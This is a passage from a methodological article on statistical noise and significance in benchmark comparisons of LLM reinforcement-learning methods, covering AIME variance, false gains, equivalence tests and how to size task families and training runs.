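Cao and colleagues also trained GRPO a second time, for a separate experiment, with the same seed and settings. The second run's pass@128 was 37.8%, compared with 41.7% in the main run. This 3.9-point gap between two runs of the same method is larger than Cue-GRPO's 3.0-point lead at pass@128.

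The paper's significance test compares the number of correct answers to each problem, so it tests average accuracy. In the main run, Cue-GRPO gave more correct answers than GRPO on 29 problems and fewer on 15 (p = 0.049). It averaged 2.5 more correct answers per problem (95% interval 1.1 to 4.1), which corresponds to its 1-point lead in pass@1 in the table. The interval was correct for the two checkpoints compared, but when the researchers trained new ones with the other two seeds, GRPO had the higher pass@1.

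Cao and colleagues could reduce the answer noise by making 1,024 attempts per problem instead of 256, which would require no new training. The standard error in pass@256 from answer noise would fall by at least half, and a problem with only one correct answer among the 1,024 would count as a quarter of a solved problem.

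## False gains and false ties in published comparisons

On a set of 30 problems, a small or useless change can look like a large improvement, and a real improvement can show up as "no significant difference". Both errors occur when the standard error is much larger than the gains researchers are looking for.

### Exaggerated and reversed gains

Suppose a new post-training method is truly 3 points better than an old one, and researchers compare the two on 30 problems with a standard error of 9 points. The power is about 6%. To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 × 9, or 17.6 points. Every significant result that favors the new method therefore shows a gain at least about six times the true one.

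Some significant results also favor the wrong method. The measured difference is above +17.6 points in 5.2% of such comparisons and below −17.6 points in 1.1%, so roughly one significant result in six has the wrong sign. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) called exaggerated effects magnitude errors and effects with the wrong sign sign errors. They recommended estimating the risk of both using a plausible effect size from outside the study.

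The table shows how both errors shrink as the number of problems grows, when the true gain is 3 points and each model makes one attempt per problem. The exaggeration is the average size of a significant difference, in either direction, divided by the true gain.

| Problems | Standard error | Power | Exaggeration | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 points | 6% | 7 times | 17% |
| 100 | 5 points | 9% | 4 times | 6% |
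| 500 | 2.2 points | 27% | 1.9 times | 0.2% |
| 2,200 | 1.1 points | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |

Many papers report a gain whenever the new method scores higher, without testing for significance. With 30 problems, the better method in this example scores higher only about 63% of the time. When it does, its lead averages 8.4 points, nearly three times the true gain.

The share of published gains that are false also depends on how many new methods work. If one in five is truly 3 points better and the rest make no difference, then on 30 problems, 5.2% of the useful methods and 2.5% of the useless ones would show a significant gain. Because there are four times as many useless methods, they would produce about two thirds of the significant gains.

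### Reporting the best of several results

Researchers usually try several variants of a method before they publish one. If ten variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score averages 1.54 standard errors above that variant's true value. Suppose all ten have the success rates of checkpoint A and attempt each of 30 problems once. Answer noise gives each score a standard error of 6.3 points, so the top score will be 9.7 points too high on average. With 16 attempts per problem, it will be 2.4 points too high.

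Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, present SURGE, which merges two checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run into a new model. With four attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the merged model scored 54.2%, while the best of 19 checkpoints from the run scored 50.8%. The difference is four correct answers out of 120.

The nine merged models, each made with a different value of the setting that controls the merge, averaged 49.9% on AIME. By Wang's rule, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.2 points from answer noise when each problem is attempted four times. The best of nine equally good models should then score about 4.8 points above their average, and the actual winner scored 4.3 points above it. The AIME scores therefore give no reason to think any one value is better than the others.

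Some details favor SURGE. The 50.8% it had to beat was the best of 19 scores, so it is probably too high as well. A rule also picks the setting from the model's weights, without using test scores. Yang and colleagues chose the rule's target value from their first experiments in mathematics, but kept it fixed for a coding model. For that model, the rule again picked the highest-scoring of nine settings, which would happen one time in nine by chance.

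The choice of benchmarks can have the same effect as the choice of variants. Chen and colleagues scored training problems by how strongly each one activates certain parts of the model, then trained on the problems with the highest, middle or lowest scores. They emphasize the lowest group, which beat random selection by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three benchmarks. Over the five benchmarks they treat as primary, the average gains were 0.9 points for the lowest group, 0.4 for the middle and 0.5 for the highest. Over all seven benchmarks, including two with only 30 and 40 problems, they were 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7.

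Choosing the variant with the highest score inflates its measured gain, because part of that score is luck that does not carry over to new data. Researchers can remove this inflation by choosing the variant on one set of problems and measuring its gain on another.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A comparison with 6% power to detect a true 3-point gain misses it 94% of the time, so a nonsignificant result is hardly evidence of a tie.

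Researchers can use an equivalence test to support a claim of equality. They first state a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two tests, one in each direction, of whether the true difference is smaller than the margin. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. Drug regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic drug is close enough to the original.

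With a standard error of 9 points, the 90% interval extends 15 points to either side of the measured difference. Even if two methods get identical scores on 30 problems, researchers can only claim that they are equal to within 15 points. For an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test when the methods really are equal, the margin would have to be 26 points.

If the true difference is zero, the number of problems needed for a margin m with 80% power is:

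n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × v / m²

The value 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Both tests have to succeed, so each can fail only 10% of the time, which gives 1.28. The first factor is 8.56, compared with 7.85 for detecting a difference. An equivalence test therefore needs about 9% more problems when the methods are exactly equal, and many more if they differ slightly. The table again assumes one attempt per problem.

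| Size of the difference or margin | Detect a difference of this size | Show equality, true difference zero | Show equality, true difference a third of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 problems | 210 | 350 |
| 5 points | 780 | 860 | 1,400 |
| 3 points | 2,200 | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 20,000 | 21,000 | 35,000 |

The margin also has to be smaller than the gains researchers consider worthwhile. Someone who would publish a 3-point gain as progress can hardly dismiss a 2.5-point difference as unimportant. Showing that two methods are equal to within 1 point takes about ten times as many problems as detecting a 3-point gain.

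### A re-evaluation of published gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many released models under the same conditions. They ran ten evaluations on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 and three on each of three larger benchmarks. Several of the models are versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B trained further with reinforcement learning. The starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between evaluations. The table shows gains over the starting model in points.

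| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Verdict of Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.6 | no significant gain |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | no significant gain |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.4 | no significant gain |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.9 | no significant gain |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 | +3.1 | modest gain, overfitted |
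| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +4.5 | modest gain, overfitted |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +4.6 | robust, significant gain |

The re-evaluation is convincing evidence against the original claims for Open-RS, whose developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. The 95% interval for Open-RS1's change in score on AIME 2024 is only about −7 to +7 points, even allowing for problem noise like that between checkpoints A and B. On MATH-500, all three Open-RS models scored within a point of the starting model.

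However, the AIME results cannot rule out smaller gains. With a standard deviation of 5 points between evaluations, the difference between two averages of ten evaluations each has a standard error of 2.2 points. The smallest detectable difference is 6.3 points for these 30 problems, or about 9 points for similar problems in general. If a method truly gained 3 points, the re-evaluation would have had a 27% chance of finding a significant difference on the same problems and about a 15% chance of supporting a claim about similar problems in general.

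STILL-3 may be a false tie. It leads the starting model by 6 points on AIME 2024, which is 2.6 standard errors if only answer noise counts, so it is probably better on those 30 problems. Adding the same allowance for problem noise reduces the lead to 1.8 standard errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues also illustrate their argument with a plot in which the gains of recent methods fall within the spread of the starting model's individual evaluations. That comparison is too strict, because the standard error of an average of ten evaluations is only about a third of that spread.

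The opposite verdicts on FastCuRL and DeepScaleR are also hard to justify, since their average gains are almost the same. The main difference is on AIME 2025, where DeepScaleR scored 3.3 points higher, which is equivalent to one problem. That gap is 1.8 standard errors when only answer noise is counted. One model's gain can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the difference between the two models isn't significant.

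The evidence of overfitting is stronger for LIMR, a model made by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025. These changes differ by about 2.7 standard errors, even with problem noise included. This could happen without anyone training on the 2024 problems. If researchers developed and published methods partly because they did well on AIME 2024, those methods would tend to do worse on a new exam.

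Many other gains survived. On MATH-500, three reinforcement learning methods raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64% to between 76% and 79%. Another model, Open Reasoner Zero, beat the instruction-tuned version of its own starting model on five of six benchmarks. (The text says it did so on all of them, but it scored 31.6% on Minerva Math, compared with 34.9%.)

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalizes more reliably than reinforcement learning. The largest gains come from fine-tuning, such as OpenThinker's 18-point gain on each AIME year. But OpenThinker was trained on solutions from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement learning methods in the table started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, so they had less left to gain. The comparison also uses released checkpoints for each method, and new training runs could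 change the results.

Researchers can also find false gains in their own work. Verma mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when he expanded the evaluation to 500. Such changes should be common, because with one attempt per problem, a checkpoint that is truly 3 points better will score lower about 36% of the time on 36 problems and about 9% of the time on 500.

### Starting scores that are too low

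A gain can also be false because the researchers underestimated the model they started from. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025) that several papers on reinforcement learning had reported starting scores well below what the same models achieved elsewhere.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) shows a similar discrepancy. It proposes REFT, which makes a model begin its practice answers with a wider range of first tokens. Kim and No report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 53.4% on MATH-500 before training, 72.0% after GRPO and 73.6% after GRPO with REFT. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1% for the same model without further training.

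The 3-billion-parameter version shows the same pattern. Kim and No report 51.4% before training and 61.0% after GRPO with REFT. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured 65.2% for the untrained model in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*.

The probable cause is a difference in evaluation settings, such as the prompt or the limit on answer length. Kim and No used the same settings for GRPO with and without REFT, so that comparison is still fair. But the apparent gain of nearly 19 points from GRPO itself may partly reflect the model adapting to those settings.

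### What the error bars include

Other recent papers report a spread over several "seeds" or "rounds", which may come from new evaluations or from new training runs.

In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate practice answers at a low and a high temperature and use the difference in reward to guide training. With a 14-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 69.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for the best competitors. Because the AIME sets are small, they repeated the evaluations of TGRL and GRPO with five evaluation seeds. They found gaps at least as large as the standard deviation between seeds and took this as support for the robustness of their results.

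Each of those five evaluations averages 16 attempts per problem, so together they make 80 attempts per problem by the same two checkpoints, with no new training runs. With one training run per method, a lead of 1.4 points is significant only if the standard deviation between runs is at most about 0.5 points.

The repeated evaluations also cover an easy comparison, TGRL against GRPO. In the main results on AIME 2024, TGRL led GRPO by 5.9 points but led another competitor, TAMPO, by only 0.1. Even the lead over GRPO is uncertain, because the discussion of training curves gives scores of 61.9% for TGRL and 60.0% for GRPO on the same benchmark, a gap of 1.9 points.

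Yang and colleagues are more careful about what their error bars mean. They say the spread comes from four evaluation rounds, not independent training runs, and they claim no significance on individual benchmarks. On AIME 2024, scores varied so much between rounds that the merged model's 3.3-point lead is only about half a standard error. Four control models, which merged the same two checkpoints along random directions, scored from 45.0% to 50.8%.

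Wu and colleagues' method, SAGE, trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and skips pairs that it predicts will be unhelpful. Their main results come from single runs, but they also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with SAGE and five times on all the pairs. The average score over eight benchmarks was 37.3% with SAGE and 36.1% without it (p ≈ 0.008). On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the standard deviations were about as large as the gains, so Wu and colleagues treat those scores only as evidence of the effect's direction.

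That is a sensible reading, but the average they rely on instead still depends on the small sets. It gives the 40 AMC problems as much weight as the 2,818 CollegeMath problems, and AMC alone supplies about a third of SAGE's average gain. In discussing the main results, they also highlight a 7.5-point gain on AMC, equal to three problems, from a single pair of 7-billion-parameter models.

| Method | What the researchers repeated | Noise in the reported spread |
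|---|---|---|
| TGRL (Lin and colleagues) | five evaluations per checkpoint | answer noise |
| SURGE (Yang and colleagues) | four evaluations per checkpoint | answer noise |
| REFT (Kim and No) | three training seeds for the core comparisons | training runs and answer noise |
| SAGE (Wu and colleagues) | five training seeds for the smallest model | training runs and answer noise |

None of these spreads includes problem noise.

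### Gains that agree across benchmarks and models

Researchers often defend small gains by pointing out that they occur on every benchmark. This argument is reasonable because, if two equally good models were compared on nine independent benchmarks, the same one would win all nine only about 0.4% of the time. Many gains too small to be significant individually can therefore be convincing together.

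This argument supports conclusions only about the part of the experiment that the researchers repeated. SURGE's first merged model beat the checkpoint it was based on across all nine mathematics benchmarks, which is decent evidence that the merged model is better, even though the AIME 2024 result alone shows very little. But all nine gains come from one training run and one merged model. If the two merged checkpoints happened to combine unusually well, that luck would raise the scores on every benchmark. A second training run gave gains on eight of nine benchmarks, and a third gave one gain and one tie. The method has therefore been tested three times, and three wins out of three give a p-value of 0.25.

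The results of Chen and colleagues show one training run raising several scores at once. Training on their lowest-scoring problems beat random selection in 13 of 15 comparisons, which covered five seeds and three benchmarks. If the 15 comparisons were independent, p would be 0.007. The gains from each seed were:

| Seed | GSM8K | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | +1.4 points | +1.8 | 0.0 |
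| 3407 | −0.2 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| 31415 | +6.0 | +7.0 | +4.2 |
| 2024 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 7 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +1.6 |

Seed 31415 has the largest gain on every benchmark and supplies more than half of the total. The five seeds are the independent units. The average gain is positive for all five, but a two-sided test based on the signs of five gains cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report the effect sizes without calling them significant.

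They are less cautious about their smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for which the highest-scoring problems seemed to work best. They suggest that the useful kind of problem changes with model size. But on MATH-500, the gains over random selection were −0.8, +6.0 and +0.2 points for the three seeds, so the apparent reversal on that benchmark comes from a single run.

Agreement across models is stronger evidence than agreement across benchmarks because each model requires its own training run. Wu and colleagues argue that SAGE's gains at four model scales offset the noise in single runs. This agreement helps, but four wins out of four give a p-value of 0.125, so their five-seed experiment is better evidence.

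Kim and No have the best case for this defense. They compared training with and without REFT in eight combinations of model and reinforcement learning algorithm, and REFT had the higher average on four mathematics benchmarks every time (p = 0.008). The AIME results alone would be unconvincing, because in the 12 comparisons for their three main models, REFT gained one or two problems ten times and tied twice. But across the eight combinations, the four-benchmark average rose by 3.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.6.

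All eight comparisons use the same problems, so that standard error leaves out problem noise. If the gain varies between problems as much as it does between checkpoints A and B, problem noise adds about 1 point to the standard error of the average, and the gain is still more than three standard errors. Its size is less certain, since it averaged only 1.7 points on MATH-500, the largest of the four sets. The comparisons also share the evaluation settings that produced such low starting scores, so REFT's advantage could differ under settings that suit the starting models better.

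## Choosing the number of tasks, instances and training runs

Researchers can use the variance formula before training anything to work out how many task families, instances and training runs a claim needs.

### A complete design

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new method beats an old one on kinds of puzzle that neither has trained on. They plan to test 200 instances from each held-out family and make three assumptions:

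- True accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs of the same method.
- The true gain has a standard deviation of 5 points between families.
- The difference between the two methods on a single instance has a variance of 0.25.

None of these values is a measurement. The spreads between runs in earlier sections ranged from about 0.5 to 5 points, so 1.5 points is plausible but could easily be wrong.

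For 80% power, the true gain has to be 2.8 standard errors. With R runs per method and F families, and with everything in squared points (so that 0.25 becomes 2,500), the design has to satisfy:

(gain / 2.8)² = 2 × 1.5² / R + 5² / F + 2,500 / (200 × F)

The left side is the maximum total variance the design allows, which is 3.19 for a 5-point gain. Three runs per method contribute 1.5, leaving 1.69 for the two family terms, which add up to 37.5/F. The researchers therefore need 37.5/1.69, or 23 families after rounding up. Eight runs per method contribute only 0.56, which reduces the requirement to 15 families.

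To detect a 3-point gain reliably, the variance of the estimated difference can be at most 1.15. Three runs per method contribute 1.5 on their own, so they can't reliably detect a gain below 3.4 points, however many families the benchmark has. Four runs would work in principle, but only with well over 1,000 families.

| True gain | Runs per method | Families needed | After correction for small numbers |
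|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 23 | about 32 |
| 5 points | 5 | 17 | about 18 |
| 5 points | 8 | 15 | about 16 |
| 3 points | 3 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 points | 8 | 65 | about 70 |
| 3 points | 16 | 44 | about 45 |

The last column replaces the normal multipliers with those of the t-distribution, because researchers estimate both spreads from the same data. It uses the Satterthwaite approximation, a method for choosing which t-distribution to use when several sources of noise have different sample sizes. The correction adds about nine families with three runs per method, because the estimate of the seed variance is poor, but only about one with eight runs.

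The cheapest design depends on how much a run and a family cost. One of Pang and Wang's training runs took about a day on a machine with eight H100 processors. At that rate, comparing two methods takes six machine-days with three runs per method and sixteen with eight, so the ten extra days save about 16 families. Writing 16 more short string functions is probably cheaper than ten machine-days, but the extra runs may be cheaper if an expert has to write and check each family. Five runs per method are a good compromise here, since they take four more machine-days than three and save about 14 families.

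The value of 0.25 is also conservative for a design with several runs, because it assumes that each method attempts each instance only once in total. If all of a method's models attempt every instance, averaging their results reduces the answer noise. With the success rates of checkpoints A and B, the uncorrected requirement for a 5-point gain would fall from 23 families to 18 with three runs, and from 15 to 11 with eight.

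### How the answer depends on the assumptions

The next table halves and doubles each assumption in turn, without the correction for small numbers.

| Assumption | 5-point gain, 3 runs | 5-point gain, 8 runs | 3-point gain, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 23 families | 15 | 65 |
| Spread between runs 0.75 points | 14 | 13 | 38 |
| Spread between runs 3 points | impossible | 41 | impossible |
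| Spread of the gain 2.5 points | 12 | 8 | 33 |
| Spread of the gain 10 points | 67 | 43 | 193 |
| Per-instance variance 0.125 | 19 | 12 | 54 |
| Per-instance variance 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 86 |

The per-instance variance matters least. Doubling the number of instances per family has the same effect as halving this variance, so going from 200 to 400 instances lowers the number of families needed in the first column by only four, and unlimited instances would lower it by eight.

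The spread of the gain between families matters much more, because the formula squares it. The spread between runs is the most dangerous to misjudge, because it can make a design impossible.

Raising the power from 80% to 90% would also increase the number of families needed in the three-run design from 23 to 43. The increase is this large because higher power requires a smaller total variance, and the seed term takes up a larger share of it.

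### Estimating the inputs from a pilot

Researchers run a pilot, a small version of the study, to measure the spreads. They might train three models with each method and test them on five families.

Researchers can estimate the spread between runs from the average scores of each method's models. If the two methods have different spreads, they can average the two variances. To estimate the spread between families, they average the gain on each family over runs and take the variance of those gains. This variance already includes the noise from having a limited number of instances. In the example above, it would be about 37.5, a spread of 6.1 points instead of 5. If the main study will use the same number of instances per family, researchers can put 37.5 into the formula. Otherwise, they should first subtract the part that comes from instances.

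The per-instance variance needs a similar subtraction. Suppose the pilot makes five attempts per problem with checkpoints A and B. The true problem variance is only 0.018, but the variance of the averaged differences would be about 0.066, because a fifth of the answer noise remains after averaging. In Wang's test on MATH-500, also with five attempts per problem, the estimate of problem noise in a paired comparison was off by about 70% without the subtraction, even with 2,000 resampled problems. More problems don't help, because every problem has the same bias.

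Pang and Wang's repeated runs show how little a small pilot reveals. On the functions that change a string's length, the three models trained on their second mixture scored 21.6%, 18.3% and 25.2%, and the three trained on the first scored 5.7%, 4.1% and 6.0%. The standard deviations are 3.5 and 1.0 points, and averaging the variances gives a spread of 2.5 points. The 95% interval for that spread runs from 1.5 to 7.3 points. At the lower end, a follow-up study of a 5-point gain could use the design above. At the upper end, it would need at least 34 runs per method, even with unlimited families. (Their own gain of 16.4 points was large enough for this uncertainty not to matter much.)

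Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they plan trials from small pilots. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* (Whitehead, Julious and colleagues, 2015) describes Browne's remedy, which is to replace the pilot's variance with the upper limit of a one-sided confidence interval for it, usually at the 80% level. If the pilot variance has k degrees of freedom (the number of independent pieces of information behind it), the 80% limit is that variance multiplied by k and divided by the 20th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.

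| Pilot | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval for a measured spread of 5 points | Multiply the variance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 runs of one method | 2 | 2.6 to 31 points | 4.5 |
| 3 runs of each of two methods, or 5 families | 4 | 3.0 to 14 points | 2.4 |
| 10 families | 9 | 3.4 to 9.1 points | 1.7 |
| 20 families | 19 | 3.8 to 7.3 points | 1.4 |

Suppose a pilot with three runs per method and five families gave exactly the variances assumed above. Multiplying both variances by 2.4 raises the number of families needed to detect a 5-point gain with eight runs per method from 15 to 50. With three runs per method, detecting that gain becomes impossible.

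This is usually excessive. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of medical pilots, found that the adjustment makes 80% of the planned studies larger than they need to be, by up to 50% for the smaller pilots. But a planner who skips the adjustment will usually make the study too small, because the pilot usually underestimates the variance (59% of the time with four degrees of freedom).

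A larger pilot is often the better solution. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds for a paired comparison, but few researchers who train language models have the budget for that many runs just for planning. Testing existing models on more families requires no training, so it makes sense to measure the spread of the gain on 20 families and to take the spread between runs from earlier experiments with similar models, if there are any.

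When the formula's assumptions look doubtful, for instance because some runs collapse, researchers can simulate the whole study instead. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces sk-power, an open-source Python library for simulating evaluations and estimating the smallest effect they can detect.

### Pooling contest years and benchmarks

Researchers who cannot write new problems can combine existing ones. Zhang and colleagues pooled four years of AIME to get 120 problems and made 16 attempts at each. For two models like A and B, pooling lowers the smallest detectable difference from 9.3 points with one year of problems to 4.6 points with four.

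In one of their comparisons, the hybrid that borrows some of the trained model's tokens scored 5.2 points higher than a base model given only the trained model's usual opening word. The 95% interval, calculated by resampling the problems, runs from 3.1 to 7.6 points. With only 30 similar problems, the interval would be about twice as wide and would barely exclude zero.

Older exams are more likely to be in the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from their reinforcement learning data, but could not do the same for the base model's pretraining data. There is no sign in the scores that contamination inflated the results, since both the base model and the trained model did worse on the older exams. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 11.9 points on the 2024 and 2025 problems and by 6.8 on the older ones. With 60 problems in each group, the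 difference between these gains could well be due to chance.

Adding more years of AIME problems can't show that a gain extends beyond contest mathematics. Combining different benchmarks supports a broader claim, and Hardy and colleagues' estimates, described earlier, suggest that it also makes rankings considerably more reliable for the same number of tasks.

The usual way to combine benchmarks is to average the scores, which can waste most of the data. Suppose B leads A by 4 points on one year of AIME and by 2 points on MATH-500, with 16 attempts per problem. The standard errors are 3.3 and 0.8 points, so the leads are 1.2 and 2.5 standard errors. The average lead is 3 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is not significant, even though the MATH-500 lead is significant alone. This happens because the average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 MATH-500 problems, so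 most of its error comes from AIME.

Wang recommends dividing each lead by its standard error and then combining the ratios. With equal weights, researchers add the ratios and divide the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. In the example, that gives (1.2 + 2.5)/√2, or 2.6 standard errors. They can also give more weight to the benchmarks they consider more important, as long as they choose the weights before seeing the results.

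This calculation assumes that the errors on different benchmarks are independent, which is reasonable for a claim about two checkpoints. For a claim about training methods, researchers should instead calculate the combined result separately for each training run and use the variation between runs.

### Rotating the held-out families

Pang and Wang wrote 24 functions and tested on six of them. Researchers with 24 families could instead test on every family once. They would divide the families into four groups of six and run four rounds, each time holding out a different group and training on the other 18 families.

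Rotation requires new training runs in each of its four rounds, four times as many as a single round, but these also count as repeated runs. With enough compute for four runs per method, researchers can train all four on the same 18 families or use one for each round. For two methods, both plans take eight runs, or about eight machine-days at Pang and Wang's rate.

Under the assumptions above, four runs with a fixed set of six test families can detect a gain of 7.6 points. Rotation lowers this to 4.6 points, because it averages over 24 families. (Both figures leave out the correction for small numbers.)

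The second figure is somewhat too optimistic because the formula treats the rounds as independent. Any two rounds share 12 of their 18 training families, so their models have much in common, and an unhelpful set of training families can affect several rounds in the same way. Rotation also leaves no families unused, so researchers who use the results to choose between variants of a method need new families to measure the winner's gain.

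Pang and Wang used a more demanding check, repeating their experiment with new functions for both training and testing. This takes as much training as another round of rotation, and the two experiments share far less than two rounds of rotation do, but it requires a second set of families.

### Generating new families by program

Writing task families used to be the main obstacle, but researchers have built large collections of them. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 environments, each a program that generates problems of one type and checks the answers. They include sorting, Sudoku, integration and many tasks adapted from programming contests. *TRON* (2026) adds 520 environments for reasoning about images.

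Zeng and colleagues held out 50 of 400 environments and drew 50 problems from each of those 50, 2,500 in total. They trained on up to 256 of the remaining environments. Because they chose the held-out environments at random, a result on them supports a conclusion about the whole collection, which is not true of most studies of unseen tasks.

Under the assumptions above, the families contribute 0.5 to the variance of a comparison on this test, and the instances contribute 1.0.

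| Runs per method | Seed term | Total variance | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.9 points |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 points |
| 8 | 0.56 | 2.1 | 4.0 points |

With one run per method, training seeds account for three quarters of the variance, and researchers also have to estimate the spread between runs from another source. A test like this already has nearly enough task families, so further effort should go into more training runs.

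The number of environments can still overstate the number of independent families. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trained models on four kinds of reasoning in an artificial world. Results for deduction tended to correlate with those for abduction (working out hidden facts from their consequences), and results for finding rules with those for analogies. The four kinds of task may therefore represent fewer than four independent families.

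The same caution applies to families that researchers make by combining existing ones. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joins environments from a pool of 300 into composite tasks for training. A test built this way could contain thousands of composites, but those that share a component would tend to show similar gains. A composite would also not be wholly unseen if one of its components appeared in training.

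Generated problems can also be wrong. *Reasoning Core* (2026), another collection, warns that a small fraction of its instances may contain errors, even after checks by external solvers, language models and human reviewers. A mistake in a generator can affect every instance of a family, so drawing more instances will not average it out. Collections of any size also contain only tasks that a program can generate and check, so a gain on them is weak evidence about legal or scientific reasoning.

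### Graded scores

Giving partial credit is another way to get more information from each instance. Wang points out that a hard problem usually yields a single bit of information, right or wrong, after a great deal of computation, and argues that smaller and harder tests will need to extract more from each problem.

Pang and Wang, for example, score a model by dividing the number of distinct correct inputs it finds by the number requested or the number submitted, whichever is larger. A model that has to find four inputs and submits five, of which three are correct, scores 3/5. Dividing by the larger number stops models from gaining credit by submitting many guesses.

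How much graded scoring helps depends on whether a model's answers to the same problem succeed or fail together. Suppose a model must find four inputs and has a 70% chance of getting each one right. If the four are independent, the graded score has a variance of 0.05 per instance, compared with 0.21 for a single right-or-wrong answer with the same mean. If the model gets all four right or all four wrong, depending on whether it interprets the function correctly, the variance is still 0.21.

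In the example with three runs, halving the per-instance variance through partial credit lowers the requirement only from 23 families to 19, because partial credit does not reduce the variation between families or runs. Partial credit also changes what researchers measure, since a method can raise the graded score without solving more problems completely.

### Choosing a few informative problems

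Researchers have also tried to keep tests small by carefully selecting subsets of a benchmark's problems, called micro-benchmarks. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested whether micro-benchmarks rank pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark.

Yauney and colleagues used published results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. In each of 50 trials, they divided the models at random into two groups. They applied four selection methods to the first group's results to pick subsets of 10 to 1,000 problems, then checked how those subsets ordered the models in the second group. One method, Anchor Points, groups problems on which models behave similarly and keeps one from each group. Another, tinyBenchmarks, uses a statistical model of each problem's difficulty. For comparison, they also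 drew problems at random.

The minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest gap between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which a subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 problems, no method of choosing the subset reached 80% for models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 points apart on GPQA. On MMLU, the gap had to be 12.5 points with 10 problems chosen by tinyBenchmarks, and 20 points with 10 random problems.

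The advantage of careful selection disappeared as the subsets grew. At about 250 problems, random sampling was competitive with the selection methods on the three larger benchmarks. With 500 problems from MMLU, tinyBenchmarks and random sampling both had a minimum detectable difference of 2 points. Anchor Points was the best method for choosing 10 problems but the worst for choosing 1,000, probably because nearly half of its groups then contained only one problem while a few groups represented a large part of the benchmark.

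This measure is much more lenient than the smallest detectable difference in earlier sections. Getting the order right 80% of the time requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for a significant result with 80% power. By Wang's rule of thumb, 500 problems give a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of 1.9 points is enough to get the order right 80% of the time. This is close to the 2 points that Yauney and colleagues measured. A significant result would require a gap of 6.3 points.

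Most comparisons of post-training methods involve models with similar scores, which small subsets of a benchmark don't rank reliably. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. No method of selecting 25 problems could reliably order those pairs. With 1,000 problems, most selection methods could order pairs more than 2 points apart, but 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

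Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, select different problems for each model, as some computerized exams do for students. They first used the results of 102 language models to estimate two properties of every problem. One is its difficulty, b, and the other is its discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model of ability θ then solves the problem with probability:

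p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A problem provides a² × p(1 − p) of information about the model's ability, which is greatest when the model has an even chance of solving the problem. After each answer, the procedure updates its estimate of θ and selects the most informative remaining problem.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on pretraining checkpoints from six models, using six benchmarks. They measured the error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark from its score, and how much scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, with lower values being better on both measures.

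| Problems | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

These are large improvements, particularly on small sets. Adaptive selection also chose fewer mislabeled problems, with an average of 0.01 in 100 problems from MMLU, compared with 0.75 for random sampling.

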